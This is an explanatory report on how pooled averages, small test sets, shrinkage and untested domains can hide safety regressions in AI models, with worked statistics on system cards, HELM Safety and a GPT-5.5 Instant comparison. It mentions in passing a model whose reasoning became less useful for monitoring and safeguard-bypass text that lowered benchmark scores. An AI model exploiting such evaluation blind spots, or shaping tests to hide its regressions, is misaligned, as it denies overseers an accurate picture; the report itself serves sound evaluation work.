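# How statistical shrinkage and small evaluation samples can hide safety regressions

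## How a safety regression can go unseen

A safety regression occurs when a new version of an AI model behaves less safely than the version it replaces, either overall or in one domain. A domain is a defined part of the test material, such as one harm category, one language or one group of users. Regressions are normal when a model is updated, because retraining changes many behaviours at once and seldom moves them all in the same direction. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra reports a typical mix of changes. Astra resisted misuse better than its predecessor and answered dangerous requests more safely, but its written reasoning had become less useful for monitoring it for misbehaviour. OpenAI could report that decline because it had tested for it separately. A developer can also miss a decline in one domain completely, even a large one.

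### What a safety evaluation measures

Developers look for regressions with safety evaluations. They give the model a set of prompts, most of them requests for something harmful, and collect its responses. A grader, often another language model, as OpenAI explains for its GPT-5 tests, then judges whether each response breaks the developer's written policy. The unsafe rate is the share of responses that break the policy. Developers tend to publish the share that comply, so a published score of 98 percent means an unsafe rate of 2 percent.

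An unsafe rate is more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often users will see unsafe responses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, describes a harder test set built around conversations that OpenAI's existing models handled badly. As OpenAI warns, the resulting error rates are much worse than those in average traffic. They are useful for showing whether the new model does better or worse than an older one on the same material, and OpenAI uses its previous production model for that comparison.

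Whether a model shows a safety regression can depend on what it is compared with. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results for harmful prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt, the standing instructions given before a conversation, Fable 5.1 had an unsafe rate of 5.33 percent, compared with 3.06 percent for its predecessor, Fable 5. On Anthropic's consumer site, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, the rates were 0.47 percent for Fable 5.1 and 0.46 percent for Fable 5. Claude Opus 5, another recent Anthropic model, had a rate of 1.46 percent on the consumer site, so Fable 5.1 was an improvement over Opus 5 there.

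Without the system prompt, Fable 5.1 was also almost two percentage points worse than Opus 5, and Anthropic traces most of that gap to one domain, illegal substances. It adds that its grading is deliberately strict, and that many of the flagged responses discouraged drug use but still contained procedural detail. This decline was large enough to show up in the overall rate, but a decline concentrated in one domain could be too small to do so.

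### Ten domains, one of them worse

Suppose a developer tests two versions of a model on ten domains, with 100 prompts in each. The old version's true unsafe rate (the rate over an unlimited supply of similar prompts) is 2 percent in every domain. In the new version, the rate falls to 1 percent in nine domains but rises to 10 percent in the tenth, say extremism.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
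| Nine domains, 900 prompts | 2% | 1% |
| Extremism, 100 prompts | 2% | 10% |
| All 1,000 prompts | 2.0% | 1.9% |

The decline in safety on extremism can go unseen because results are averaged, the sample is too small, shrinkage hides it, or nobody tested that domain.

Averaging can hide a regression even when the sample is not unlucky. The developer should expect about 20 unsafe responses from the old version and 19 from the new one, with ten of the 19 coming from extremism. Pooling, which combines the results from several domains into one figure, shows this as a small improvement. That figure is correct, and for some purposes it is the right one. Users who spread their requests evenly over the ten domains will receive slightly fewer unsafe responses than before, but requests about extremism will produce five times as many.

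The average looks even better if the developer has fewer prompts for the bad domain. With 20 extremism prompts and 100 in each of the others, the expected overall rate falls from 2.0 to 1.2 percent (11 unsafe responses in 920), because extremism has less weight in the total. The smaller sample also makes the estimate for extremism less precise than those for the other domains.

Some developers publish little more than the pooled figure. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) reports the change in text safety from the previous model as one figure, an improvement of 1.35 percentage points, with no breakdown by harm domain. Google DeepMind adds that its staff reviewed flagged content by hand and found that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. This is reassuring about the responses they read, but readers outside the company still cannot tell whether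 safety improved in every domain or declined in some.

### Sampling error and the p-value

A developer who looks at extremism on its own avoids the averaging problem, but now has only 100 prompts per version to go on. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of possible prompts. Another draw would have produced a somewhat different unsafe rate. Sampling error is the difference between the measured rate and the true rate that comes from this luck of the draw, and the standard error gives its typical size:

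SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Here p is the unsafe rate as a fraction and n is the number of prompts. At an unsafe rate of 10 percent on 100 prompts, the standard error is 0.03, or 3 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many prompts. The formula assumes the prompts are independent. If they come in related groups, such as one question in several languages, the true uncertainty is larger. Miller found that correcting for this tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test.

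A 95 percent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in 95 of 100 repetitions of the test. The usual formula is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives roughly 4 to 16 percent for the new version's extremism score. This formula is unreliable when unsafe responses are rare. For 2 unsafe responses in 100, it gives a range that starts below zero, while an exact method gives 0.2 to 7.0 percent.

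To compare two versions, evaluators usually compute a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two versions were equally unsafe. By convention, they call a gap "statistically significant" if its p-value is below 0.05. When nothing has changed, this threshold limits false alarms (reported regressions that are only noise) to about 5 percent of comparisons.

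Suppose the extremism counts exactly match the true rates, with 2 unsafe responses from the old version and 10 from the new. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, calculates the probability that randomly dividing the 200 responses into two sets of 100 would split the 12 unsafe ones at least as unevenly as 2 and 10. This probability, the p-value, is 0.033, so the developer reports a regression.

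The exact confidence intervals for these two counts overlap, since the new version's starts at 4.9 percent and the old version's ends at 7.0 percent. Overlap is therefore a poor test of whether two models differ. In one part of the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI nonetheless infers from overlapping intervals that its models show no statistically meaningful difference in gender stereotyping. That conclusion may well be right, but the overlap does not establish it.

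### How often the test would catch the decline

The counts will seldom come out exactly as expected, so a developer planning a test needs to know how often it would detect a real regression. This is the test's statistical power, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines as the probability that an experiment detects a specified effect when the effect is present.

For the extremism domain, the chance of detecting the increase can be calculated exactly. If the old version gives no unsafe responses in 100, the new one must give at least 6 before Fisher's test (two-sided, at the 5 percent level) finds a significant difference. If the old version gives 1, the new one must give at least 8, and if the old version gives 2, the new one must give at least 10. Each pair of counts has a known probability under true rates of 2 and 10 percent, and the probabilities of all the pairs that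 reach significance add up to a power of 59 percent. The test would therefore miss a fivefold increase in unsafe responses about two times in five.

With 20 prompts per version, the test's power is only 3 percent. The old version gives no unsafe responses in about two-thirds of tests, and the test then detects the regression only if the new version gives at least 5, when the expected number is 2. In 23 percent of tests the new version would give no more unsafe responses than the old one, and in 12 percent it would give none.

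The minimum detectable change is the smallest true change that a test of a given size would detect with a stated power, usually 80 percent.

| Prompts per version | Standard error at a 10% unsafe rate | Power to detect a rise from 2% to 10% | Smallest rise detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.7 points | 3% | from 2% to about 37% |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 59% | from 2% to about 12.6% |

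Detecting the rise to 10 percent with 80 percent power would take roughly 160 prompts per version in this one domain, which a developer could manage even across ten domains. Detecting smaller changes takes many more prompts, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the change. In a worked example with plausible but invented score variances, Miller calculates that detecting a difference of 3 percentage points would take 969 questions.

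Some ways of increasing a test's statistical power take less work than writing new prompts. In another of Miller's examples, taking ten responses instead of one to each of 198 questions reduces the minimum detectable change from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. The extra responses reduce the randomness in the model's answers, but not the luck involved in choosing the questions. A paired comparison, which tests both versions on the same prompts and analyses the prompts on which they differ, usually helps too. The calculations above don't use pairing, so they somewhat understate what a well-designed test of the same size could detect.

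Published safety tests can be small enough to hide a regression. Anthropic reports that, without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately in 60 percent of long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, give or take 14 points, and Opus 5 in 69 percent, give or take 9. With the error bars combined, the change from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1 could be anywhere from a fall of about 26 points, which would be a large regression, to a rise of about 8.

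### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no difference"

A non-significant result may mean that the versions are about equally safe or that the test was too small to detect a difference, and the p-value does not distinguish between the two. With 20 extremism prompts per version, the developer would find "no significant difference" 97 percent of the time, even though the new version is five times as likely to respond unsafely.

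Medical statisticians have complained about this error for decades. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients, although the reported calculation showed that it needed 1,800. The trial had a 5 percent chance of finding a clinically worthwhile difference if one existed. Its investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. Altman and Bland propose looking at the size of the difference and its confidence interval, not just the p-value.

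AI safety reports use the same wording. In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI calls the new model "comparable" to its predecessor in most domains of disallowed content, and defines that as not statistically significantly different. A reader who skips the definition will probably take "comparable" to mean "about as safe", which is a much stronger claim.

A developer who releases a model whenever no domain shows a significant decline has an incentive to run smaller tests, because they are less likely to detect a decline. A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof, because the new version passes only if the data show that it is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance.

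### Shrinkage, and domains that nobody tested

Testing every domain separately makes false alarms more likely. Ten independent comparisons, each with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, carry a 40 percent risk of at least one. Small samples also produce erratic scores, so there are good reasons to borrow information across domains. Altman and Bland's article gives an example from 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks. Only five trials were significant on their own, but the combined data showed a 22 percent reduction in deaths. Pooling worked there because the trials all measured much the same benefit, whereas in the ten-domain example extremism changed in the opposite direction from the other nine domains.

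Shrinkage is a milder form of borrowing. It moves a domain's measured score toward a value predicted from the other domains, because an extreme score from a small sample is probably partly due to luck. The fewer prompts a domain has, the further its score usually moves. If the extremism score is 10 percent and neighbouring domains are at 1 percent, shrinkage lowers the extremism score toward theirs, and lowers it most when it is based on only 20 prompts.

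A small sample cannot settle whether a domain really is different from the others, and so whether shrinking its estimate toward the average is a correction or a mistake. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) explain in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* that too much pooling biases the estimate and too little leaves it unstable. They also warn that a method tuned for average accuracy can conceal errors in a small subgroup.

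No statistical method can detect a regression in extremism if extremism was never among the ten domains. Without it, the measured unsafe rate in the example falls from 2 percent to 1 percent, and every tested domain improves. Testing more prompts of the same kinds would only make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues more generally that even a test with no unsafe responses places no upper limit on the harm rate in actual use, unless one assumes that the test prompts resemble what users send.

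That assumption looks doubtful for some well-known tests. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries. On a standard measure of textual similarity, the test prompts scored about 0.18 against one another and about 0.06 against the real queries. But the real queries came from ordinary use, and Kaur notes that the test prompts may be much closer to what deliberate attackers send. Nobody has published a large collection of real attacks to check this against.

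## The HELM Safety average and what it hides

HELM Safety is a public leaderboard that ranks language models by their average score on five safety benchmarks, each a fixed set of prompts with its own scoring rule. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) launched it in November 2024 with results for 24 models. Until then, developers had mostly reported results on a few safety tests they chose themselves, which made their models hard to compare. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which only 12 had been used to evaluate leading models. The leaderboard makes comparison easier by running the same five benchmarks on every model.

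### Five tests, one average

| Benchmark | What the model receives | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Multiple-choice questions that invite a social stereotype | up to 1,000, from a pool of 58,492 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Short, obviously harmful requests | 100 |
| HarmBench | Requests for help with cybercrime, misinformation, chemical weapons and similar harms | 400 |
| Anthropic Red Team | Prompts from conversations in which testers tried to draw out harmful answers | 995 |
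| XSTest | Harmless prompts that sound dangerous, mixed with harmful ones | 450 |

Stanford CRFM's *Reproducing Leaderboards* gives the limit for BBQ. The other counts come from Stanford AIMS's entries for *HarmBench*, *SimpleSafetyTests*, *Anthropic Red Team* and *XSTest*, which republish HELM's results for each prompt.

HELM marks a BBQ answer correct only if it exactly matches the right option. For the other four benchmarks, two language models (GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B) grade every response, and HELM averages their grades. On XSTest, a model loses points for refusing harmless questions as well as for helping with harmful requests, so a lower score may only mean that the model has become more cautious. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher scores mean less risk. The overall score is the plain mean of the five benchmark scores, so each benchmark has one-fifth of the weight, regardless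 of its size.

### The scores of November 2025

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, retrieved the following scores on 3 November 2025. The middle column is calculated from the institute's figures.

| Model | HarmBench | Mean of the other four | HELM Safety average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
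| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Grok 4 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

Almost every model scored close to the maximum on four of the five benchmarks. These six models all scored at least 0.92 on each of the four, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored at least 0.96. Without HarmBench, the first three models would have tied.

HarmBench still separated the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.33 below GPT-5 on HarmBench but only 0.07 below it on the average, because HarmBench counts for a fifth of the average and the other four tests added almost nothing to the gap. A reader who saw only Gemini's average of 0.91 would probably think it did fairly well on every test, when it fell short on about a third of HarmBench.

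Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that most models from 2024 and 2025 have HELM Safety averages between 0.90 and 0.98. It suggests that the leading models are converging on a ceiling where the tests may be too coarse to tell them apart. Four of the tests do have this problem, but much of the remaining bunching comes from the averaging, which hides HarmBench scores that range from 0.40 to 0.98 in the table.

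Even a high HarmBench score on this leaderboard reflects only how a model responds to direct requests. HELM leaves out the 16 attack methods that the original benchmark applies to its requests. When Kaiyom and colleagues added text designed to bypass a model's safeguards, the scores of nine models fell by 26 percent on average, and GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 0.90 to 0.60.

### The last release, and a case from 2026

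According to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*, the latest release is version 1.17.0, from 24 November 2025. Stanford AIMS counts 81 models in it and now labels HarmBench saturated too, a label that fits the best models but not the weaker ones. There will probably be no successor, because Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* states that volunteers have maintained HELM since 1 June 2026 and that the leaderboards will receive no new evaluations.

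The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists HELM Safety scores for some newer models, retrieved on 31 May 2026, but does not identify who ran the tests. One of these models is a later version of Grok, which has a higher average than Grok 4 but much lower scores on some of the individual benchmarks.

| | Grok 4 | Grok 4.3 | Effect on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.40 | 0.91 | +10.2 points |
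| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.92 | 0.98 | +1.2 |
| BBQ | 0.94 | 0.63 | −6.2 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 0.96 | 0.89 | −1.4 |
| XSTest | 0.97 | 0.96 | −0.2 |
| Average | 0.84 | 0.87 | +3.6 |

The gain on HarmBench is large and probably matters more than anything else in the table. But the score fell by 31 points on BBQ and by 7 on Anthropic Red Team, and someone who saw only the averages would conclude that Grok had become slightly safer.

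The BBQ decline may reflect a scoring fault rather than a real increase in bias. In the same set of results, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.00 on BBQ and Mistral Large scored 0.14, although random guessing among the three options would get about a third right. The scoring software probably failed to recognise many of the answers. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports a similar problem in a cybersecurity test, where Gemma-4 scored 46 percent when software extracted the answer from its text and 87 percent when the testers compared the probabilities it gave to each option. Reading Grok's answers would show which explanation is right, but a rising average gives people no reason to check them.

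The averages also include these odd scores inconsistently. Gemini 3.1 Pro's published average of 0.87 omits its BBQ score and is the mean of the other four. Including BBQ would lower it to 0.70. Mistral's average of 0.67 does include its score of 0.14.

### A decline inside one benchmark

A domain that makes up only part of a benchmark goes through two rounds of averaging. Suppose that 20 of HarmBench's 400 prompts concern one domain, and that the unsafe rate there rises from 5 to 55 percent, or from 1 unsafe response to 11. For simplicity, count every response as simply safe or unsafe. The ten extra unsafe responses lower the HarmBench score by 10/400, or 2.5 points, and the HELM Safety average by a fifth of that:

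change in average = 1/5 × 20/400 × 50 points = 0.5 points

A drop of half a percentage point may not change the displayed score on a leaderboard that shows scores from 0 to 1 with two decimal places. The domain carries 1 percent of the total weight, so it can lower the average by at most one percentage point, even if the model goes from refusing every such request to fulfilling every one.

This decline would be easy to detect in the domain itself, even with a sample this small. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.001 for an increase from 1 to 11 unsafe responses in 20. Pooling the domain with the rest of HarmBench makes the decline harder to detect. If the unsafe rate elsewhere stays at 5 percent, the benchmark total rises from 20 to 30 unsafe responses in 400, with a p-value of about 0.19, which most evaluators would attribute to chance.

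### Weights and Simpson's paradox

HELM counts its five benchmarks equally, so one unsafe response on SimpleSafetyTests lowers the overall score by 0.2 points, about ten times as much as one on Anthropic Red Team. If HELM counted all prompts equally instead, SimpleSafetyTests would make up about 3 percent of the overall score rather than 20 percent. Neither weighting reflects how often people make such requests or how much harm the answers could do.

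If the weights used in the average change between two versions of a model, the average can move in the opposite direction from all of its parts, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. In the invented example below, the developer has replaced many of the extremism prompts with fraud prompts between releases.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 10 unsafe of 500 (2%) | 27 unsafe of 900 (3%) |
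| Extremism | 50 unsafe of 500 (10%) | 15 unsafe of 100 (15%) |
| All prompts | 60 of 1,000 (6.0%) | 42 of 1,000 (4.2%) |

The new version is 50 percent more likely to respond unsafely in each domain, but its overall unsafe rate is lower because most of its prompts now come from the easier domain. On the old mix of prompts, its rate would have been 9 percent.

HELM's method largely prevents this as long as every model answers the same prompts, but test sets do change. Kaiyom and colleagues listed 321 HarmBench prompts in 2024, and the latest release has 400, so a difference between early and late scores may come from the test rather than the models.

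Missing grades can have the same effect. When Kaiyom and colleagues tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a grader, it graded only 73 percent of one weak model's HarmBench responses, often refusing because the material was harmful. Dropping the ungraded responses would remove some of the worst ones. The two graders HELM chose graded at least 99.8 percent of the same responses.

Unsafe rates can differ greatly between easy and hard prompts. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on two sets of harmful prompts. Unsafe rates ranged from 2 to 33 percent on the first set, but eight models exceeded 40 percent on the second, which hides the harmful request in a longer task. Anyone who pooled the two sets could lower the overall rate just by adding more prompts of the first kind.

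### What averages are good for

Averages are still useful to a buyer or regulator who has to compare dozens of models and can't study every domain of each. A published average also at least prevents companies from quoting only their best result. HELM publishes the five separate scores too, so readers could see Gemini's 0.65. Kaiyom and colleagues say that HELM Safety cannot show that a model is safe, and they use the separate scores to identify weak spots.

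The average has its greatest statistical advantage when a model gets slightly worse everywhere. Suppose a model is tested on ten domains with 100 prompts each, and its true unsafe rate doubles from 2 to 4 percent in all of them. A test of any single domain would detect this about 4 percent of the time, and at least one of the ten tests would detect it about a third of the time. A single test on all 1,000 prompts would detect it about 70 percent of the time. A developer who stopped looking at the average would miss many broad declines, which can affect more users than a narrow one.

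### Worst domains and separate hazards

One way to supplement the average is to publish the worst domain's score next to it. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) makes a similar comparison for 13 models. Its benchmark divides multi-turn conversations into categories called risk mechanisms, and the paper compares each model's overall mean on those conversations with its mean on its two weakest mechanisms. The median gap was 0.73 scale points. GLM-4-32B scored 1.31 overall and 0.15 on its two weakest mechanisms.

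The worst score is also the one most likely to be partly due to chance. If all ten domains have a true unsafe rate of 2 percent and are tested with 100 prompts each, the highest observed rate will average about 4.4 percent. A developer who reacts to the worst domain after every test, without confirming the result on fresh prompts, will often be responding to noise.

Other benchmarks report results by hazard. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers 12 hazard categories and grades models on a five-step scale from "Poor" to "Excellent". AIR-Bench, which Stanford also hosts, measures how often a model refuses harmful requests in four broad areas. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists an AIR-Bench average of 0.93 for GPT-5, and its 2026 index lists the same average for GPT-5.5. Between the two models, the score for system and operational risks, which include cybersecurity,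 fell from 0.98 to 0.89, while scores in the other three areas rose by 0.02 to 0.04.

Some of that fall could be intentional, if OpenAI wanted the model to refuse fewer security questions. The 2026 figures also need some caution, because Gemini 3.1 Pro's average in the same table is lower than all four of its area scores, which is impossible for a weighted average of them. The breakdown is still more useful than the unchanged average because it shows where to look.

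AIR-Bench divides 5,694 prompts among 314 detailed risk categories, or about 18 per category, which is too few to reliably detect even a fivefold rise in the unsafe rate. Four broad areas can each be measured well, but their scores can hide a decline in a single category, so a developer has to decide in advance which narrow domains should get more prompts.

### Pass/fail scoring and severity

Breaking results down by domain does not settle how much each failure should count. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166, or 79 percent, rely solely or mainly on pass/fail rates. With pass/fail scoring, a rude joke and usable instructions for a weapon can each count as one failure. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. Most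 of the 210 also report a single figure without a confidence interval.

Yu and colleagues propose, among other things, weighting failures by how common each kind of request is. They multiply the share of requests that a model does not refuse by the share of real conversations that contain such requests. For Claude 3 Haiku, the unrefused share was 2.2 percent for self-harm and 15.2 percent for sexual content, a sevenfold difference. Self-harm requests made up 0.05 percent of conversations in their data and sexual content 5.9 percent. By their formula, an unrefused self-harm request would occur about once in 90,000 queries and an unrefused sexual one about once in 110. (The paper prints a lower frequency for sexual content, which does not follow from its own formula.)

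Weighting by frequency alone would make a decline on self-harm almost invisible, because those requests are so rare. Yu and colleagues therefore want to weight by severity too, as in safety engineering, where risk combines a harm's likelihood and severity.

Weighting failures by severity can turn an apparent improvement into a decline. In the earlier ten-domain example, the overall failure rate fell slightly even though performance on extremism got worse. If an extremism failure counts five times as much as any other, the weighted failure rate rises from 2.0 to 4.2 percent. It rises for any extremism weight above 1.125.

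A developer could also choose the weights after seeing the results, to get the verdict it wanted. Pass/fail counts are cruder, but they are harder to manipulate this way, and an outsider can check them with a simple test. If the developer publishes those counts for every domain, readers can apply their own weights.

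## GPT-5.5 Instant: falls that were not statistically significant

Publishing a score for every domain stops an average from hiding a decline, but readers then have to judge which declines are real. OpenAI's May 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, a ChatGPT model for everyday conversations, shows how hard that can be. It compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant, in eight domains of disallowed content. Each score is the share of responses that do not break OpenAI's policy.

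| Domain | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.927 | 0.957 | +3.0 |
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.925 | 0.934 | +0.9 |
| Self-harm | 0.884 | 0.878 | −0.6 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.845 | 0.810 | −3.5 |
| Sexual content | 0.857 | 0.806 | −5.1* |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.943 | −5.7 |
| Hate | 0.904 | 0.827 | −7.7 |
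| Gore | 0.867 | 0.703 | −16.4* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant change. OpenAI calls the new model "comparable" to the old one in the six domains without one, although the scores for extremism and hate fell further than the score for sexual content. This can happen because significance also depends on how many prompts a domain has and how the individual responses changed. OpenAI published neither for these tests.

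### How McNemar's test works

OpenAI used the exact paired McNemar test, a standard method for comparing two sets of yes-or-no results on the same cases. Both models answer the same prompts. On most prompts the two responses are both safe or both unsafe, which favours neither model, so the test counts only the prompts on which one response is safe and the other is unsafe.

If the models are equally safe overall, each of those prompts is as likely to have gone from safe to unsafe as from unsafe to safe, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability that fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the prompts did:

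p = 2 × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,k)] / 2ⁿ

Here n is the number of prompts on which the models differ, k is the smaller of the two counts, and C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i prompts out of n. If the two counts are equal, p is 1.

*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) uses data from 21 children tested for over-reactive airways before and after a stem cell transplant. One child had the condition both times and 12 never had it. Of the other eight, seven developed the condition and one lost it, so p = 2 × (1 + 8)/256 = 0.070. The share of children with the condition rose from 10 to 38 percent, but the change was not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

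The test can therefore give very different p-values for the same fall. Suppose the hate domain had 100 prompts and the new model gave eight more unsafe responses than the old one. If eight responses got worse and none improved, p would be 0.008. If 20 got worse and 12 improved, p would be 0.22, because a net fall of eight can easily happen by chance when many responses change in both directions. OpenAI could show which case is closer to the truth by printing the number of responses that got worse and the number that improved beside each score.

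A result can be significant only if at least six responses changed. Five changes in the same direction give p = 2/32, or 0.063, and six give 0.031. The 5.1-point fall in sexual content has an asterisk marking it as significant, so that domain must have at least about 115 prompts if OpenAI took one response per prompt.

### Three prompts about extremism

Extremism seems to have had far fewer prompts. The card also lists two older Instant models, and the four extremism scores are 1.000, 0.981, 1.000 and 0.943. These match multiples of 1/53 after rounding, which suggests about 53 prompts, with zero, one, zero and three unsafe responses. A set of 106 prompts would also fit, but then six responses would have got worse and none improved, and the card would have marked the fall with an asterisk.

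GPT-5.3 Instant gave no unsafe responses on extremism, so no response could improve. With 53 prompts, exactly three responses got worse, which gives a p-value of 2/8, or 0.25. The table shows how many responses would have had to change for the fall to be statistically significant. Its last column gives the mid-p value, which comes from a less strict variant of the test.

| Responses that got worse (none improved) | Fall in the score | Exact p-value | Mid-p value |
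|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.7 points | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 7.5 points | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 9.4 points | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| 6 | 11.3 points | 0.031 | 0.016 |

The extremism score would have had to fall from 1.000 to 0.887 or lower to be marked with an asterisk as statistically significant. Even if the new model's true unsafe rate on such prompts were 10 percent and the old model's were zero, the test would detect the difference only 44 percent of the time. The new model's true rate would have to be about 14.5 percent for the test to have 80 percent power.

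The choice of test is part of the difficulty. The exact test guarantees a false-alarm rate below 5 percent, but with few prompts the rate is far lower than that. Fagerland and colleagues calculated the rate in 9,595 scenarios. With 35 to 60 pairs, it averaged 2.1 percent for the exact test and 3.7 percent for the mid-p test, which did not exceed 5 percent in any scenario. The mid-p value is the exact p-value minus the probability of the observed split. In the airway example, this lowers p from 0.070 to 0.039. Fagerland and colleagues advise against reporting the exact test because it misses too many real differences.

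The mid-p test would have lowered the minimum number of changed responses needed for significance from six to five, without requiring more prompts. It would not have changed OpenAI's verdict on extremism, where only three responses changed.

### Error bars with few prompts

A range of plausible changes is more informative here than a verdict of "comparable". In 2024, when most developers reported such results without error bars, Miller recommended publishing the difference between two models' scores on the same questions, along with its standard error. He also recommended that new tests have at least 1,000 questions. OpenAI now compares models on the same questions but doesn't publish the differences with error bars, and its extremism domain probably has about 50 questions.

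Miller's formulas rely on the central limit theorem, which states that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. That assumption is reasonable for 1,000 questions, but not for 53. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the usual 95 percent interval on simulated results with known true scores. With 100 questions, the interval contained the true score only 92.5 percent of the time, and it did worse with fewer. They set no fixed minimum, but their full title warns against using the method with fewer than "a few hundred datapoints". They also point out that the problem can affect a large benchmark if its parts measure different things, because each part needs its own error bars.

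The usual formula for a 95 percent confidence interval works especially poorly for safety scores because they are often close to 1. When a model gives no unsafe responses, the formula returns an interval of zero width, as if the model's true unsafe rate were known to be zero. A model with a true unsafe rate of 2 percent would give no unsafe responses on 53 prompts about a third of the time, so the interval would contain the true rate only about 66 percent of the time.

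One of the two replacements Bowyer and colleagues recommend is the Wilson interval, a 1927 formula that still works when the observed rate is near 0 or 100 percent. It gives a range of 0 to 6.8 percent for 0 unsafe responses in 53, and 1.9 to 15.4 percent for 3 in 53. A related method combines the two ranges to estimate the difference, and it shows that GPT-5.5 Instant could be anywhere from 2 percentage points safer than its predecessor on extremism to 15 points less safe. The new model would not pass a non-inferiority test on data like these unless the margin were very wide.

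Their other replacement is a Bayesian calculation, which starts from an assumption about how likely each unsafe rate is and updates it with the results. Treating every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely at the start, and ignoring the pairing, gives a 94 percent probability that GPT-5.5 Instant is less safe on extremism than GPT-5.3 Instant. This is compatible with a p-value of 0.25 because the p-value is calculated on the assumption that nothing changed, whereas the Bayesian calculation gives that possibility no special weight. A developer who knows that most updates change little would start from a different assumption and get a lower probability. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the neutral starting point because the error bars then depend on the test results rather than the evaluator's expectations.

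### Many small falls together

A broad decline is easier to detect in pooled results than in single domains, including with McNemar's test. If four responses get worse and one improves in each of six domains, each domain has a p-value of 0.38, and a developer would call all six comparable. Pooling the six domains gives 24 responses that got worse and six that improved, with a p-value of 0.001.

Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) give a similar example in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, in which five studies each have a p-value of 0.10 but their combined p-value is 0.01. They consider it one of the worst errors in comparing studies to treat such results as evidence of no effect.

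In OpenAI's table, six of the eight domains fell, and the unweighted mean went from 0.901 to 0.857. OpenAI doesn't publish the data needed for a pooled McNemar test, but the p-value can be roughly estimated. If every domain had only 53 prompts, the standard error of the difference between the two means would be about 2.2 points without the benefit of pairing. The fall of 4.4 points would be twice that, giving a p-value of about 0.045. The real p-value is probably lower, because the sexual content domain must have had at least twice that many prompts.

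This is good evidence that the new model did worse on these tests overall, but much weaker evidence that the decline was broad. Gore and sexual content, the two domains OpenAI starred, account for 61 percent of the fall. The other six domains fell by an average of 2.3 points, only about one standard error under the same assumption.

The card also gives scores for four domains of harmful requests that include an image and three domains of simulated conversations about mental health. All seven scores fell, though most only slightly. The score for extremism with images, for example, fell from 0.987 to 0.969. OpenAI describes the image results as on par with the old model and the regressions as having "low statistical significance".

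Together with the six unstarred domains in the main table, that makes 13 changes without an asterisk, 11 of them falls. If the models were equally safe and each score were as likely to rise as to fall, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2 percent of the time. So these falls were probably not all noise. But this count doesn't show which of them were real, and it gives a fall of 0.1 points the same weight as one of 7.7. A fault in the grading could also push several scores the same way.

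### The overlapping intervals in the bias test

OpenAI based its finding of no meaningful difference in gender stereotyping on overlapping confidence intervals, not on McNemar's test. The bias test has more than 600 prompts, each sent with a typically male or female name, and measures harmful differences between the responses. The score, where lower is better, rose from 0.0072 for GPT-5.3 Instant to 0.0101 for GPT-5.5 Instant, a 40 percent increase.

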